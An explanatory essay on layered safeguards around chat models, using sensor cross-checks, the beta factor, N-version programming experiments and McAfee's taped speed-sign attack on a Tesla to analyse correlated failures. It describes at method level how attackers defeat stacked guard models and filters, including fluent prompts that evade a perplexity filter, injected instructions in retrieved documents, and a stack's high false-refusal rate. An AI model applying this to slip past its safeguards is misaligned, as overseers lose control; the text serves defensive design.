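# Lessons from driver-assistance sensor cross-checks for layered safeguards on AI models

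## Why a second check helps, and when two checks fail together

A traffic sign reader is a driver-assistance system that works out which speed limit applies to a car. A camera behind the windscreen films the road, and an image classifier, a program trained on labelled photographs, finds the signs and assigns each one a class such as "limit 50". The car shows the result to the driver, and some cars also use it to set their speed. The result can be wrong because dirt or glare makes one digit look like another, or because the camera picks up a sign meant for an exit lane. A carmaker can add a second source for the speed limit, such as a digital map that stores the limit for each stretch of road. If the camera reading is 80 on a street where the map has 30, the software can discard the reading or use the lower of the two.

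Chat models have a similar problem. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, such as for help with building a weapon, but a user can sometimes phrase the request so that the model answers anyway. A language-model safeguard is a component that developers put around the model to catch harmful requests or answers that its training fails to stop. One common kind is the guard model, a separate model that classifies prompts or answers as allowed or not allowed under a safety policy. If the chat model produces a harmful answer, the guard model can still block it before it reaches the user. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, also test several other kinds, including probes, which are small classifiers that work on the chat model's internal activations, and filters that block text to which a language model assigns a very low probability.

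Several safeguards around one system form a stack. If one check misses a problem, another may catch it. How much this helps depends on whether the checks miss different cases. Alotaibi and Ahmed report that guidance on securing language models recommends stacking, partly on the stated assumption that different defences probably make uncorrelated mistakes, but that nobody had measured this for any pair of safeguards.

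### Redundancy, diversity and shared causes

Much of the vocabulary comes from older safety engineering, particularly nuclear engineering. Two identical pumps are redundant because either can do the job. Diversity is a stricter requirement. The 2022 interim edition of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) glossary defines it as two or more independent systems for one function whose attributes differ, so that a common cause is less likely to disable them all. The attributes can be working principles, operating conditions, manufacturers or design teams. One of the glossary's examples is an automatic shutdown that triggers on a pressure limit and also on a temperature limit.

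Diverse redundancy means doing the same job in two or more different ways, so that one fault is less likely to defeat them all. A camera and a road map are an example. Two cameras that feed the same classifier meet the definition only partly, because the second camera helps if a stone cracks the first one's lens but not if the classifier misreads a sign.

A common-mode failure occurs when several checks fail together because of one shared cause. The IAEA uses "common cause failure" for any failures that one event causes, and "common mode failure" only for those in which the components also fail in the same way. The distinction matters little for safeguards, because nearly all the failures of interest happen in the same way, with a bad case getting through.

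A shared cause needs a route to both components. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, who study software in digital control systems, call this route the coupling mechanism and make it part of the definition. Heat can be the cause of two disk failures, and the room that both disks stand in is the coupling. For language models, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give some plausible candidates:

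- An input classifier that cannot parse Telugu in transliteration sits in the same stack as an output classifier with the same gap, so a harmful request in that form passes both.
- A language-model judge, meaning a general language model that developers ask to rule on another model's answer, comes from the same model family as the model it judges. An input that fools one fools the other.
- One model with no permissions summarises untrusted documents for a second model that has permissions. An attack that travels inside the summary reaches the second model, and the two layers have become one.

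Darapaneni and colleagues base their argument for these cases on the design of the systems and do not measure how often they occur. Checks can also fail together with no visible link between them, because some inputs are harder than others for almost any method.

"Independent" has an engineering meaning and a statistical one. The IAEA calls equipment independent if it keeps working whatever other equipment does, and also keeps working through the effects of the event it is meant to handle. In statistics, two checks are independent if the failure of one does not change the probability that the other fails. The calculations below use the statistical meaning. Two classifiers on separate servers easily meet the first engineering condition, since one can keep running when the other crashes. The second condition is much harder for a safeguard to meet, because the event it has to handle is the input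 itself, and the wording that gets a request past the chat model may also mislead the guard model.

### Two errors and two voting rules

A check can make two kinds of error. Its miss rate is the share of bad cases it lets through, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it stops or flags. For a chat model, a false alarm is a false refusal, such as blocking a nurse's question about a drug overdose. Because the two rates are measured on different cases, one can be low while the other is high. For example, a check that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero and a false alarm rate of 100%.

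With two or more checks, the designer also has to choose how to combine their results. Under the any-one-blocks rule, the stack stops a case if at least one check flags it. This reduces misses, because a bad case has to get past every check, but each check adds its own false alarms. Under the all-must-agree rule, the stack stops a case only if every check flags it. This reduces false alarms but increases misses, because a bad case gets through if even one check fails to flag it.

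The better rule depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A car that brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there can cause a crash, which is a reason to require two sensors to agree before it brakes. Stacks around chat models usually favor letting any one safeguard block, since a wrong refusal wastes some of the user's time and a wrong answer may do much more harm. Alotaibi and Ahmed use this rule for their assembled stack, under the slightly confusing name "unanimity veto". An attack succeeds only if every safeguard admits it.

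The price of that rule grows with the number of checks. If each of n independent checks raises a false alarm on a share f of harmless cases, a harmless case passes all of them with probability (1 − f)^n, and the stack's false alarm rate is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If each check has a false-alarm rate f of 2%, the combined rate is 4.0% for two checks, 9.6% for five and 18.3% for ten. For two checks with different rates, the combined rate is 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂). Darapaneni and colleagues apply this formula to an input filter and an output filter. With the rates they assume, the pair wrongly blocks 4.9% of legitimate requests.

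A stack of safeguards can refuse more harmless prompts than an estimate based on its individual safeguards would suggest. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured the false refusal rates of safeguards one at a time and combined them, which gave an estimate of 60% on harmless test prompts. The assembled stack refused 83%. Benchmark prompts are not everyday traffic, and nobody would deploy a chat model that refused so much, but the gap is still a reason not to estimate a stack's false alarm rate from its parts.

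### How often two checks miss the same case

Stacking safeguards is meant to help because, if the layers fail independently, their miss rates multiply. Darapaneni and colleagues illustrate this using assumed rates for a user who types a malicious instruction directly into the chat. The model refuses 60% of such attempts, an input classifier stops 70% and an output filter stops 50%, so the share that gets through is 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 6%. In the same exercise, layering helps very little against instructions hidden in a document that the model retrieves. Adding the input classifier only lowers the attack success rate from 80% to 76%, because the classifier doesn't check the document. A layer that can't detect an attack adds almost no protection, even if its errors are independent of the other layers' errors.

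For two checks that look at the same input, an exact formula replaces the assumption of independence. Take a set of cases that both checks ought to stop, and give each check a score of 1 for every miss and 0 for every stop. The average score of a check is its miss rate, p₁ or p₂. The average of the product of the two scores is the joint miss rate, the share of cases that both checks let through. The difference between the joint miss rate and p₁p₂ is the covariance of the scores, and dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations, √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)), gives their correlation. This is the failure correlation, phi, a number from −1 to 1 for how strongly the misses coincide. Rearranged, the definition becomes

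joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + phi × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose each check misses 10% of harmful requests. If phi is 0, the joint miss rate is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If phi is 0.4, the second term adds 0.4 × 0.09, or 3.6 percentage points, and the joint miss rate is 4.6%. Out of a thousand harmful requests, 46 get through, while a designer who assumed independence would expect 10. The second check misses 46% of the requests that the first check missed, compared with 10% of harmful requests overall.

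That second check is still worth having, because it cuts misses from 10% to 4.6%. Alotaibi and Ahmed make the general point that another layer helps whenever it blocks anything the first one admits, and that correlation shrinks the gain without removing it. But a positive phi undermines the safety claim, because a developer who has multiplied the miss rates will report a combined miss rate that is several times too low.

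The table extends the example to both voting rules. Each check misses 10% of harmful cases and raises a false alarm on 2% of harmless ones. In the correlated columns, phi is 0.4 for both kinds of error.

| | Misses, phi = 0 | Misses, phi = 0.4 | False alarms, phi = 0 | False alarms, phi = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 10% | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Any-one-blocks | 1% | 4.6% | 4.0% | 3.2% |
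| All-must-agree | 19% | 15.4% | 0.04% | 0.8% |

Under either rule, correlation increases the error the rule is meant to reduce and slightly reduces the other. The relative increase is even larger for all-must-agree than for any-one-blocks, since the false alarm rate under all-must-agree rises about twentyfold.

The formula has limits, two of which Alotaibi and Ahmed set out. It assumes that both checks work in parallel on the same unchanged input. Deployed stacks often run their checks in sequence, and a layer that rewrites the prompt or adds text to it changes what the next layer receives. Phi is also hard to compare between pairs, because it can reach 1 only when the two miss rates are equal. Suppose one check misses 10% of cases and another misses 1%. Even if the weaker check misses every case the stronger one misses, and so adds nothing, phi is only about 0.30, which a reader could mistake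 for a mild correlation. With three or more checks, the phi values of all the pairs no longer determine how often the whole stack misses.

### The beta factor

Reliability engineers have met the same problem with pumps, valves and disks, and many of them model it with a single number, the beta factor (β). It is the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause and also disable its partner. If a component fails at a rate λ, the model assigns a rate of (1 − β)λ to failures that affect it alone and βλ to failures that affect the whole group.

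ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method*, a help page for reliability software, gives the example of two disks that hold identical copies of the same data. Each disk fails 0.017 times a year, and past records put beta at 0.08, meaning that 8 of every 100 disk failures came from overheating that destroyed both disks. If we ignore repairs, the probability that two fully independent disks would both fail in a given year is about 0.017², or 0.03%, which is roughly one year in 3,500. The probability that overheating alone destroys both is 0.08 × 0.017, or 0.14%. Adding the chance of two separate failures brings the total to about 0.16%, or one year in 620. Overheating therefore makes the loss of both copies more than five times as likely, even though it causes only 8% of disk failures.

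The example also shows why further copies stop helping. A third disk in the same hot room would make it very rare for all the disks to fail independently in one year, but the 0.14% from overheating would not change if the heat reaches all three. Moving one disk to another room would help more. Beta and phi are nearly equal when failures are rare, and for the pair of disks phi is 0.079.

Beta is hard to estimate well. Chatri, Azhar and colleagues (2026), in *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project*, write that common cause failures are rare but can significantly reduce the availability of a nuclear plant's safety systems. Few plants will see enough of them to estimate a rate from their own records, which is a strong reason to exchange records internationally. Where records are scarce, experts can use a method from the industrial safety standard IEC 61508. They answer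 a checklist about a system's design and operation, and the total score maps to a value of beta. The result is more a structured judgement than a measurement. Shorthill and colleagues adapt the method to software, which needs it because two identical copies of a program will fail together on any input that triggers a bug in the code.

### Accidents and attackers

Beta and phi both describe how often things happen under given conditions, which is reasonable for accidental failures. Nobody arranges for glare to fall on a sign when the map is out of date, and an engineer who logs enough kilometres can estimate how often the two coincide. The estimate will hold as long as the roads, weather and equipment stay roughly the same.

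Past miss rates no longer predict future ones when an attacker is adaptive, meaning that they know or probe the safeguards and shape inputs to pass them. Even without adapting, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts against a joint miss rate of 1% has a 63% chance of at least one success, and at a rate of 4.6% the chance is 99%. Real attackers also learn from each refusal, and they can reuse or share an input that works.

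A safeguard's miss rate means little without a description of the attack. One of the safeguards that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested was a filter for improbable text. It blocked all of the harmful prompts that ended in a machine-generated string of odd characters, a miss rate of 0%. At the same setting, it blocked none of the 100 prompts that a search program had assembled from fluent English sentences, a miss rate of 100%.

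The same applies to correlation. A phi measured on ordinary harmful traffic describes how strongly the misses of two checks are correlated in that traffic, but an attacker can choose different inputs and will look for a property the checks share. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite earlier work on combined classifiers in which an attacker who targets a shared property defeats the whole group with the effort needed to defeat one member. Two checks could therefore show a phi near zero in testing and still both fail against an attacker who finds such a property.

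Yet using different kinds of checks may also help more against an attacker than testing each check separately would suggest. Fluent wording gets a prompt past a filter for improbable text but doesn't help it past a guard model that classifies by meaning. Far fewer inputs may pass every check than one would expect from separate attacks on each, which is why Alotaibi and Ahmed take separate measurements of the checks one at a time, on shared inputs and as an assembled stack.

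## Separately written programs that failed on the same inputs

Software engineers asked whether separately built components fail independently long before anyone layered safeguards around a chat model. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other. All N versions run on the same input, and a voter passes on the majority's output. If the versions fail independently, so that their failure rates multiply, the combined system fails far less often than a single version. Writing N versions costs about N times as much as writing one, so the method was mostly limited to safety-critical systems. Language models have since made programs much cheaper to write, and people are experimenting with the method again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

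By the mid-1980s the Airbus A310 ran two different programs to control its slats and flaps, and Swedish State Railways ran two to control traffic around Gothenburg, where any disagreement between them turned the signals red. Some engineers argued that a system that took a vote among several versions could use less reliable programs than a system that ran only one, and one suggestion was to buy versions by mail order from hobbyists. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption behind these systems and proposals, that programs written separately fail independently.

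### Twenty-seven programs and a million test cases

Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads simulated radar reflections, checks fifteen mostly geometrical conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson took the problem from an earlier experiment and rewrote the specification to remove the ambiguities found there. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases to enter the experiment. The sets were different so that testing would not filter the same faults out of every program.

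Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on one million random cases. For each case, they compared each program's 241 results with those of a 28th program, which had already been tested on several million cases, and counted any discrepancy as a failure.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, the worst failed on 9,656 cases (just under 1%), and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 127 such cases, roughly a tenth as many. The difference is far too large to be chance, with a test statistic of 100.51 against the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

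Failures shared by three or more programs exceeded the prediction by even more. They occurred on 704 of the million cases, when fewer than one would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two cases, eight of the 27 programs failed.

The dependence varied a lot from pair to pair. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them, so it could not have corrected any of version 8's errors. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been 0.3. Phi for the pair is still only 0.59, because version 20 also failed on 613 other inputs. Version 6 and the least reliable program, version 22, failed together on 15 inputs, not far above the 11 expected under independence.

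Voting still reduced failures. Knight and Leveson later reported, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, that three-version systems built from these programs had an average failure rate of 0.004%, compared with 0.07% for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the three-version rate would have been about 0.0001%.

### Shared misconceptions and hard inputs

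Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half involved two or more versions. The faults they describe as unique to one version were ordinary slips, such as a wrong array index in a function call. The shared ones were subtler. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but with limited precision they can differ in borderline cases. Another condition required the program to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two possibilities.

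Programs that shared a misconception didn't always fail on the same inputs. The cosine fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each affected program, but more than one of them failed on the same case only eight times. The straight-line fault caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed on every case where the second did.

Different faults could also make programs fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson write that many of the faults behind the coincident failures looked unrelated and sometimes sat in quite different parts of the programs. The link was what the programs had to compute for that input. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) followed up with a detailed study of the faults. Inspecting two programs for identical mistakes is therefore a poor way to find out whether they will fail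 together, and one has to run both on the same inputs and count the failures they share.

When asked in a questionnaire which parts of the problem had given them the most trouble, the programmers gave surprisingly similar answers, which suggests why separately written programs fail on the same inputs.

### The difficulty function

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown mathematically that differences in difficulty between inputs are enough to make failures dependent. The difficulty of an input x, written d(x) here, is the share of all the programs programmers might write for a given specification that would fail on x.

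Now pick two programs at random, each without regard to the other. On one particular input x, each fails with probability d(x), so both fail with probability d(x)². In use, inputs vary. Averaged over them, the probability that one program fails is E[d], and the probability that both fail is E[d²]. Independence would give (E[d])² for both, and the gap is

E[d²] − (E[d])² = Var(d),

the variance of the difficulty. A variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if d has the same value for practically every input. So unless all inputs are equally hard, two separately written programs will on average fail together more often than independence predicts, even if their authors never met and made no mistake in common.

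Suppose 90% of inputs have a difficulty of 0 and the other 10% have a difficulty of 0.5. Each program fails on 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%, of inputs. Both fail on 0.1 × 0.5², or 2.5%, which is ten times the 0.25% expected if their failures were independent. If the first program fails, the input must be one of the hard ones, on which the second program fails half the time. Phi for the pair is 0.0225 / (0.05 × 0.95), or about 0.47.

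In this example, the effect of adding programs depends on the voting rule. If one correct program is enough, as when any one safeguard can block a harmful answer, each added program halves the failure rate. Three programs then all fail on 1.25% of inputs, which is a useful reduction but far above the 0.0125% that independence would predict. If the majority decides, adding programs doesn't help. The majority is wrong on half of the hard inputs whether there are three programs or 301, so the system still fails on 5% of inputs. On inputs with a difficulty above 0.5, a larger vote does worse than a smaller one because most of the programs are wrong.

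Eckhardt and Lee also work through a milder case, in which no input defeats more than 10% of programs and the average program fails on 0.02% of inputs. Five versions with majority voting cut the failure rate about a hundredfold, but would cut it more than a hundred-thousandfold if failures were independent. Getting below one failure in a billion takes seventeen versions, rather than the five that would be enough under independence. They chose these difficulty values for illustration because there was almost no data for estimating real ones. Their result is also an average over possible programs, so a particular pair may fail on entirely different inputs.

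### Choosing methods that find different inputs hard

In Eckhardt and Lee's model both programs come from the same population, so the same inputs are hard for both. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, drop that restriction. If developers write one program with method A and the other with method B, each method has its own difficulty function, and the probability that both programs fail is

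E[d_A × d_B] = E[d_A] × E[d_B] + Cov(d_A, d_B).

Unlike a variance, the covariance can be negative. This happens when inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the programs then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

In the earlier example, suppose that each method still has a difficulty of 0.5 on 10% of inputs and 0 elsewhere, but that the hard inputs may differ between methods. Each program still fails on 5% of inputs. If the two hard sets are identical, both programs fail on 2.5% of inputs. If the sets overlap only as much as chance would produce, on 1% of inputs, both fail on 0.25%, as independence predicts. If the sets don't overlap at all, the programs never fail together. A designer who can choose the methods may therefore be able to make joint failures rarer than independence predicts.

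How well different methods prevent shared failures depends on whether they change which inputs are hard. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, having programs written at two universities 3,000 miles apart did not change which inputs were hard. Every shared fault found in their preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities.

### Objections to the experiment

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading proponent of N-version programming, and his former students. They objected that the programmers were students, that the problem was small, with a six-page specification, and that the programs were written without a prescribed development method and tested too little. They argued that better practice would have eliminated most of the faults.

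Knight and Leveson reply that the rival experiments also used students, and that professionals might make more similar errors, since students' mistakes are plausibly more random. One Irvine participant with over ten years of professional experience made errors that caused failures on the same inputs as those of a Virginia student with no professional experience. They also point out that the students tested their own programs before the 200 acceptance cases, and that the average failure rate was lower than in any UCLA experiment that had published one. They add that UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed algorithms, which left programmers less room to differ.

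Avizienis and his colleague Michael Lyu also reported that, in their own experiment at UCLA, they found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 they removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answer that this counts faults, while independence is a property of failures, and that the UCLA experiment had not tested whether the programs failed independently. I find this the most convincing of their replies, because in their own experiment different faults had made programs fail on the same inputs.

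The objection about relying on a single problem is stronger, and the original paper acknowledges that the result may not extend to other programs. A second experiment has since weakened this objection. Four universities produced 20 programs for a different project led by NASA, and a group that included John Kelly, one of the critics, again found that failures were not independent (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*). However, both experiments used small programs, and neither gives a measure of dependence that an engineer could apply to another system.

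Aircraft makers disagreed about whether the extra versions were worthwhile. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that Airbus used diverse software on its A320, A330 and A340 families, although certification of the aircraft did not depend on it. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping teams apart would have restricted the conversations between software and system engineers that catch errors in the requirements, which every version would inherit. Nobody had reported a catastrophic failure caused by software design in the diverse systems, but the published data were too limited to show how much diversity had contributed to that record.

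### When the shared cause is an attacker

All of these calculations average over inputs as they happen to arrive, but an attacker can choose which inputs to send. In the example with 10% hard inputs, an attacker who can recognise the hard ones and sends only those raises the chance of defeating two randomly chosen programs from 2.5% to 25%.

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, argue that probability still applies to attacks, because a system's owner doesn't know when the next new one will succeed. But attacks change which causes of failure the components share. If an attacker has to guess a separate, well-chosen password for each server in a redundant group, the effort grows in proportion to the number of servers. If all the servers run software with the same back door, breaking into the rest after the first takes almost no extra effort. And if one corrupted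 server can subvert the whole group, each additional server gives the attacker another way in. Placing servers on different continents protects them well against floods, but may do little against an attacker who controls hijacked computers all over the internet.

They recommend choosing components whose weaknesses are known and complementary, an approach they call tailored diversity, and apply it to intrusion detectors, programs that watch a network for signs of attack. The best pair may not be the two detectors with the lowest miss rates. Suppose there are two equally common types of attack, and every detector misses 10% of one type and 60% of the other. Each detector then misses 35% of attacks on average, so ranking by average miss rate can't separate them. The table gives the joint miss rates for two possible pairs, assuming the detectors' misses are independent within each attack type.

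| Pair of detectors | Even mix of attacks | Only type 1 | Only type 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both weak on type 2 | 18.5% | 1% | 36% |
| One weak on each type | 6% | 6% | 6% |

Multiplying the averages would give 12.25% for either pair. The last two columns matter because attackers control the mix of attacks, as Littlewood and Strigini note. Attackers can double their success rate against the first pair by switching entirely to type 2, but switching gains them nothing against the second. Littlewood and Strigini therefore want detector tests to report results by type of attack. The few published tests often gave only an average.

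Even the 6% depends on the assumption of independence within each type, which fails if attackers find a variant that both detectors miss.

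## A taped speed-limit sign, and what a road map would have added

In February 2020 the security company McAfee reported that a strip of black tape about two inches long, stuck on the 3 of a 35 mph sign, had made a Tesla's camera read the speed limit as 85 mph. When the driver switched on cruise control, the car began to accelerate towards that speed. McAfee's researchers were adaptive attackers in the sense used above, because they kept changing the sign and watching how the camera read it.

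McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes eighteen months of research on advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS). The researchers began in a laboratory with a webcam and an image classifier they had built themselves. They first designed stickers that made the classifier misclassify a stop sign as an "added lane" sign. Cars did not yet brake for stop signs on their own, so the researchers moved on to speed-limit signs, which some cars did use. One set of stickers made the classifier read 35 as 45, and the same attack worked on three widely used image classifiers.

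They then tested whether two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, would misread a speed-limit sign with stickers on it. Both cars had a camera with the EyeQ3 chip from Mobileye, a large supplier of driver-assistance cameras. The researchers did not know how Mobileye's software worked, but the stickers caused it to misread the sign almost at once. They used fewer and fewer stickers, expecting the effect to stop, until only the one piece of tape was left.

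### From the sign to the set speed

Tesla's Model S owner's manual for software version 8.0 explains how the car uses speed-limit signs to set its speed. The test cars may have run a later version, but the steps in the manual match what McAfee saw.

1. The camera detects a speed limit sign, and the classifier turns it into a number.
2. A feature called Speed Assist decides which limit applies and displays it. The manual has it compare the sign with "GPS data", meaning the limit stored for the car's position.
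3. The driver pulls the cruise control lever, and cruise control takes the limit from Speed Assist as its set speed.
4. The car accelerates to the set speed unless the radar and camera detect a vehicle ahead.

On paper, the car had a second source in step 2, yet it still displayed 85. McAfee does not say what limit, if any, the car had stored for the test road. The database may have had no entry there or a wrong one, or Speed Assist may have given the sign priority. The manual says entries can be missing or outdated but does not explain how the software resolves conflicts between the sign and the database.

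For step 3, the manual lists no second source for the speed limit. Cruise control uses either the limit plus any margin the driver has chosen or the car's current speed, whichever is greater, so this comparison can't stop a limit that is too high. The manual's only fixed ceiling is 150 km/h (93 mph), which is too high to stop a reading of 85 mph.

Another safeguard depended on the same reading. On residential roads and roads without a centre divider, Tesla's steering assistant limited the car to 10 km/h above the detected speed limit. A false reading of 85 mph would raise that cap to about 91 mph. If the car detected no limit, the cap was 70 km/h, or 43 mph, so the car would have been safer missing the sign than misreading it.

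Step 4 did bring in other evidence. Stumpf (2020), in *Here's What's Really Going on in That Video of a Tesla*, points out that cruise control mainly responds to the car in front, so the tape could not make a Tesla ram stopped traffic. But Tesla warns in its manual that cruise control may not brake for stationary vehicles, especially above 80 km/h (50 mph) when the car ahead changes lane and reveals one. A false limit of 85 mph pushes the car into the speed range where Tesla considers this check least reliable.

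### How far the test went

The Register's *Researchers trick Tesla into massively breaking the speed limit* reports that McAfee ran 125 trials with different stickers over four days. In 43 of them, the strip was on the 3, and the camera read the sign as 85 in 25 of those 43 trials, or 58%. With so few trials, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 72%. Whenever the camera misread the sign, cruise control adopted the wrong limit.

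The test conditions were also narrow. The car was rolling slowly, and the driver switched on cruise control after the 85 appeared on the display, then braked at about 50 mph. A car already on cruise control would probably have passed the sign without speeding up because, according to Tesla's manual, the set speed doesn't change with the limit until the driver pulls the lever again. *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1* (Beene, 2020) reports that Steve Povolny, McAfee's head of threat research, thought it "quite improbable" that anyone would use the attack before cars drive themselves.

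Stumpf estimates that about 50,000 Teslas had the vulnerable camera. Up to 5.7 million vehicles of various makes may have had the same chip, but nobody seems to have repeated the test on the other makes. McAfee tested a 2020 car with Mobileye's latest camera, and the tape did not fool it. McAfee calls this testing "very limited", and it is weak evidence of how the newer camera would handle an alteration designed for it.

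In MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour*, a Mobileye spokesperson played down the result, suggesting that the altered sign would fool a human too and saying that the camera was not designed for autonomous driving. The company added that autonomous cars would not rely on sensing alone, and that other data, "such as crowdsourced mapping", would provide "more robust redundancies".

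### Why a map is a different kind of evidence

Mobileye's argument for maps is sound within limits. Tape on a sign changes the camera's image but not the speed limit stored in a database, which the car looks up by its position. To make both sources give 85, an attacker has to tape the sign and also corrupt the database or falsify the car's position. External checks on language models, such as a permission list that a prompt can't edit, have a similar advantage.

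A second classifier would have added much less. McAfee designed its laboratory attack against only one classifier, but it fooled four, so a car that compared two of them could have found that both gave the same wrong speed limit. Martinović, Mateo Sanguino and colleagues (2025), in *One Possible Path Towards a More Robust Task of Traffic Sign Classification*, argue that sign reading is especially vulnerable because it relies solely on the camera, and other sensors, such as lidar (which measures distance with laser light), can't correct it. They are right that lidar is not much help here, but they overlook the road map as a way to check the camera's reading.

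The camera and the map also tend to fail in different places in ordinary driving. Low sun, dirt on the windscreen or a truck in front can hide a sign without affecting the stored limit. Roadworks can make the stored limit wrong while leaving the sign readable. The map company TomTom's *Unified Speed Restrictions* gives the example of a road with a stored limit of 100 where a construction sign lowers it to 70. The camera and the map are therefore closer to Littlewood and Miller's two methods that tend to fail on different inputs than to two programs written the same way.

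Tesla has taken speed limits from both cameras and stored data, but for a time some of its cars used only stored data. Tesla stopped using Mobileye cameras in 2016, and a 2017 edition of its *How Speed Assist Works* says the cameras "cannot detect speed limit signs at this time". Tape on a sign could not fool those cars, but if the stored limit was out of date, they had no camera reading to check it against. Ubergizmo (2020) reported in August that an update had restored sign reading on newer cars.

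### How current cars combine the two

Intelligent speed assistance, which shows the speed limit and warns the driver or slows the car when it is speeding, has been mandatory for new vehicle types in Europe since 2022, according to *Euro NCAP* (European Transport Safety Council, 2026). *TISA Guideline* (van der Laan, de Laine and Leonard, 2025), an industry document on map quality, describes the camera and the map as complementary sources that a car can "fuse" into one answer. Current systems typically use both, and the usual standard for accuracy is 90%.

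EVKX's *Intelligent Speed Assistance* explained in July 2026 that a car combining sign readings with map data has to determine which source is more current, and whether a sign applies to its lane, vehicle class, time of day and direction of travel. None of these documents gives a particular carmaker's rule for doing so.

A map can check the camera or substitute for it, and TomTom's *Intelligent Speed Assistance* mentions both uses. The map verifies the limit the camera reads from a sign, and supplies the limit itself if the camera fails. In the second case the display still shows a limit, but nothing checks it. The car also lacks a cross-check on a road without signs, where it has only the map, and on a new road that the map doesn't yet include, where it has only the camera.

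Nobody seems to have published how often the camera and map are wrong together. Road tests check the limit that the car finally displays. Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, used a 100 km route until 2025, according to its *On-road driving*. What Car?'s *2026 car safety update* describes Euro NCAP's new tests, which cover at least 2,000 km per car over about five days in several countries, with one camera filming the instrument display and another the road ahead. These tests should produce good estimates of how often the combined system is wrong. To find out how often both sources failed on the same stretch of road, testers would also need the car's separate camera and map readings.

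Earlier scores are only weak evidence that combining cameras with maps helps. In TomTom's summary of Euro NCAP's 2019 tests of 56 cars, camera-based systems averaged 2.4 points out of 3 for speed assistance, and the perfect score went to a system that used both camera and map. TomTom sells maps, and a single top score could have other causes.

### What camera and map can share

The most serious shared cause is that cameras help to make the maps. When Speed Assist first appeared, Electrek noted that Tesla seemed to be storing the signs that owners' cars had read in a database, which it could use to confirm speed limits. The 2020 update that Ubergizmo reported also used the cameras "to improve the accuracy of speed limit data on local roads". Mobileye's "crowdsourced mapping" also uses data from many cars, and *Intelligent Speed Assistance for Safer Driving*, a white paper from the supplier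 Elektrobit, has a section on sharing sensor data to keep location information up to date.

This weakens the claim that tape can't alter a stored record. The change wouldn't be immediate, but if the tape stays up, passing cars may copy the false limit into the map. More cars would not necessarily prevent this, because cars with the same camera can make the same mistake. If every passing car had the EyeQ3 camera and misread the sign at McAfee's rate of 58%, a database that stored the most common reading would store 85. A map is better protected if it also uses official records or different cameras, or if a person must review any large change before it takes effect.

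A second shared cause is the car's position. Tesla warns in the version 8.0 manual that the GPS can place a car on the wrong one of two neighbouring roads, such as a freeway and the surface street beside it, and so give it the wrong limit. The camera can make the same mistake by reading the other road's sign, so both sources could agree on the wrong limit. Position also matters for signs without a number, such as one that marks the end of a restriction, because the car needs a stored rule to turn the sign into a speed, and that rule may depend on the country. Van der Laan and colleagues list finding the correct country among the points on which the European rules are too vague.

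When a speed limit has recently changed, usually only the map is wrong, because the camera can read the new sign. Both can be wrong if something hides that sign, such as a truck blocking the view at the start of roadworks. The map still has the old limit, and the camera may still be using the last sign it read, which shows the old limit too. Kia's *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist*, from a 2026 manual, lists new roads and roads under construction among the places where the function may not work properly.

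### A worked example

In an invented example, a car passes 100,000 speed limit signs, and the camera is wrong on 1% of them and the map on 5%. If the errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.05%, of the signs, which is 50 signs compared with 1,000 for the camera alone. Even a little copying between the camera and the map would raise that number considerably.

Now suppose that a tenth of the camera's errors are already in the map, because earlier cars with the same camera misread the same signs. The overall error rates stay the same. Both sources are wrong on those 100 signs, and about 44 of the camera's other 900 errors coincide by chance with the map's other 4,900. Both are therefore wrong on about 144 signs, nearly three times as many as under independence. Phi is still only 0.04, partly because the two error rates are so different.

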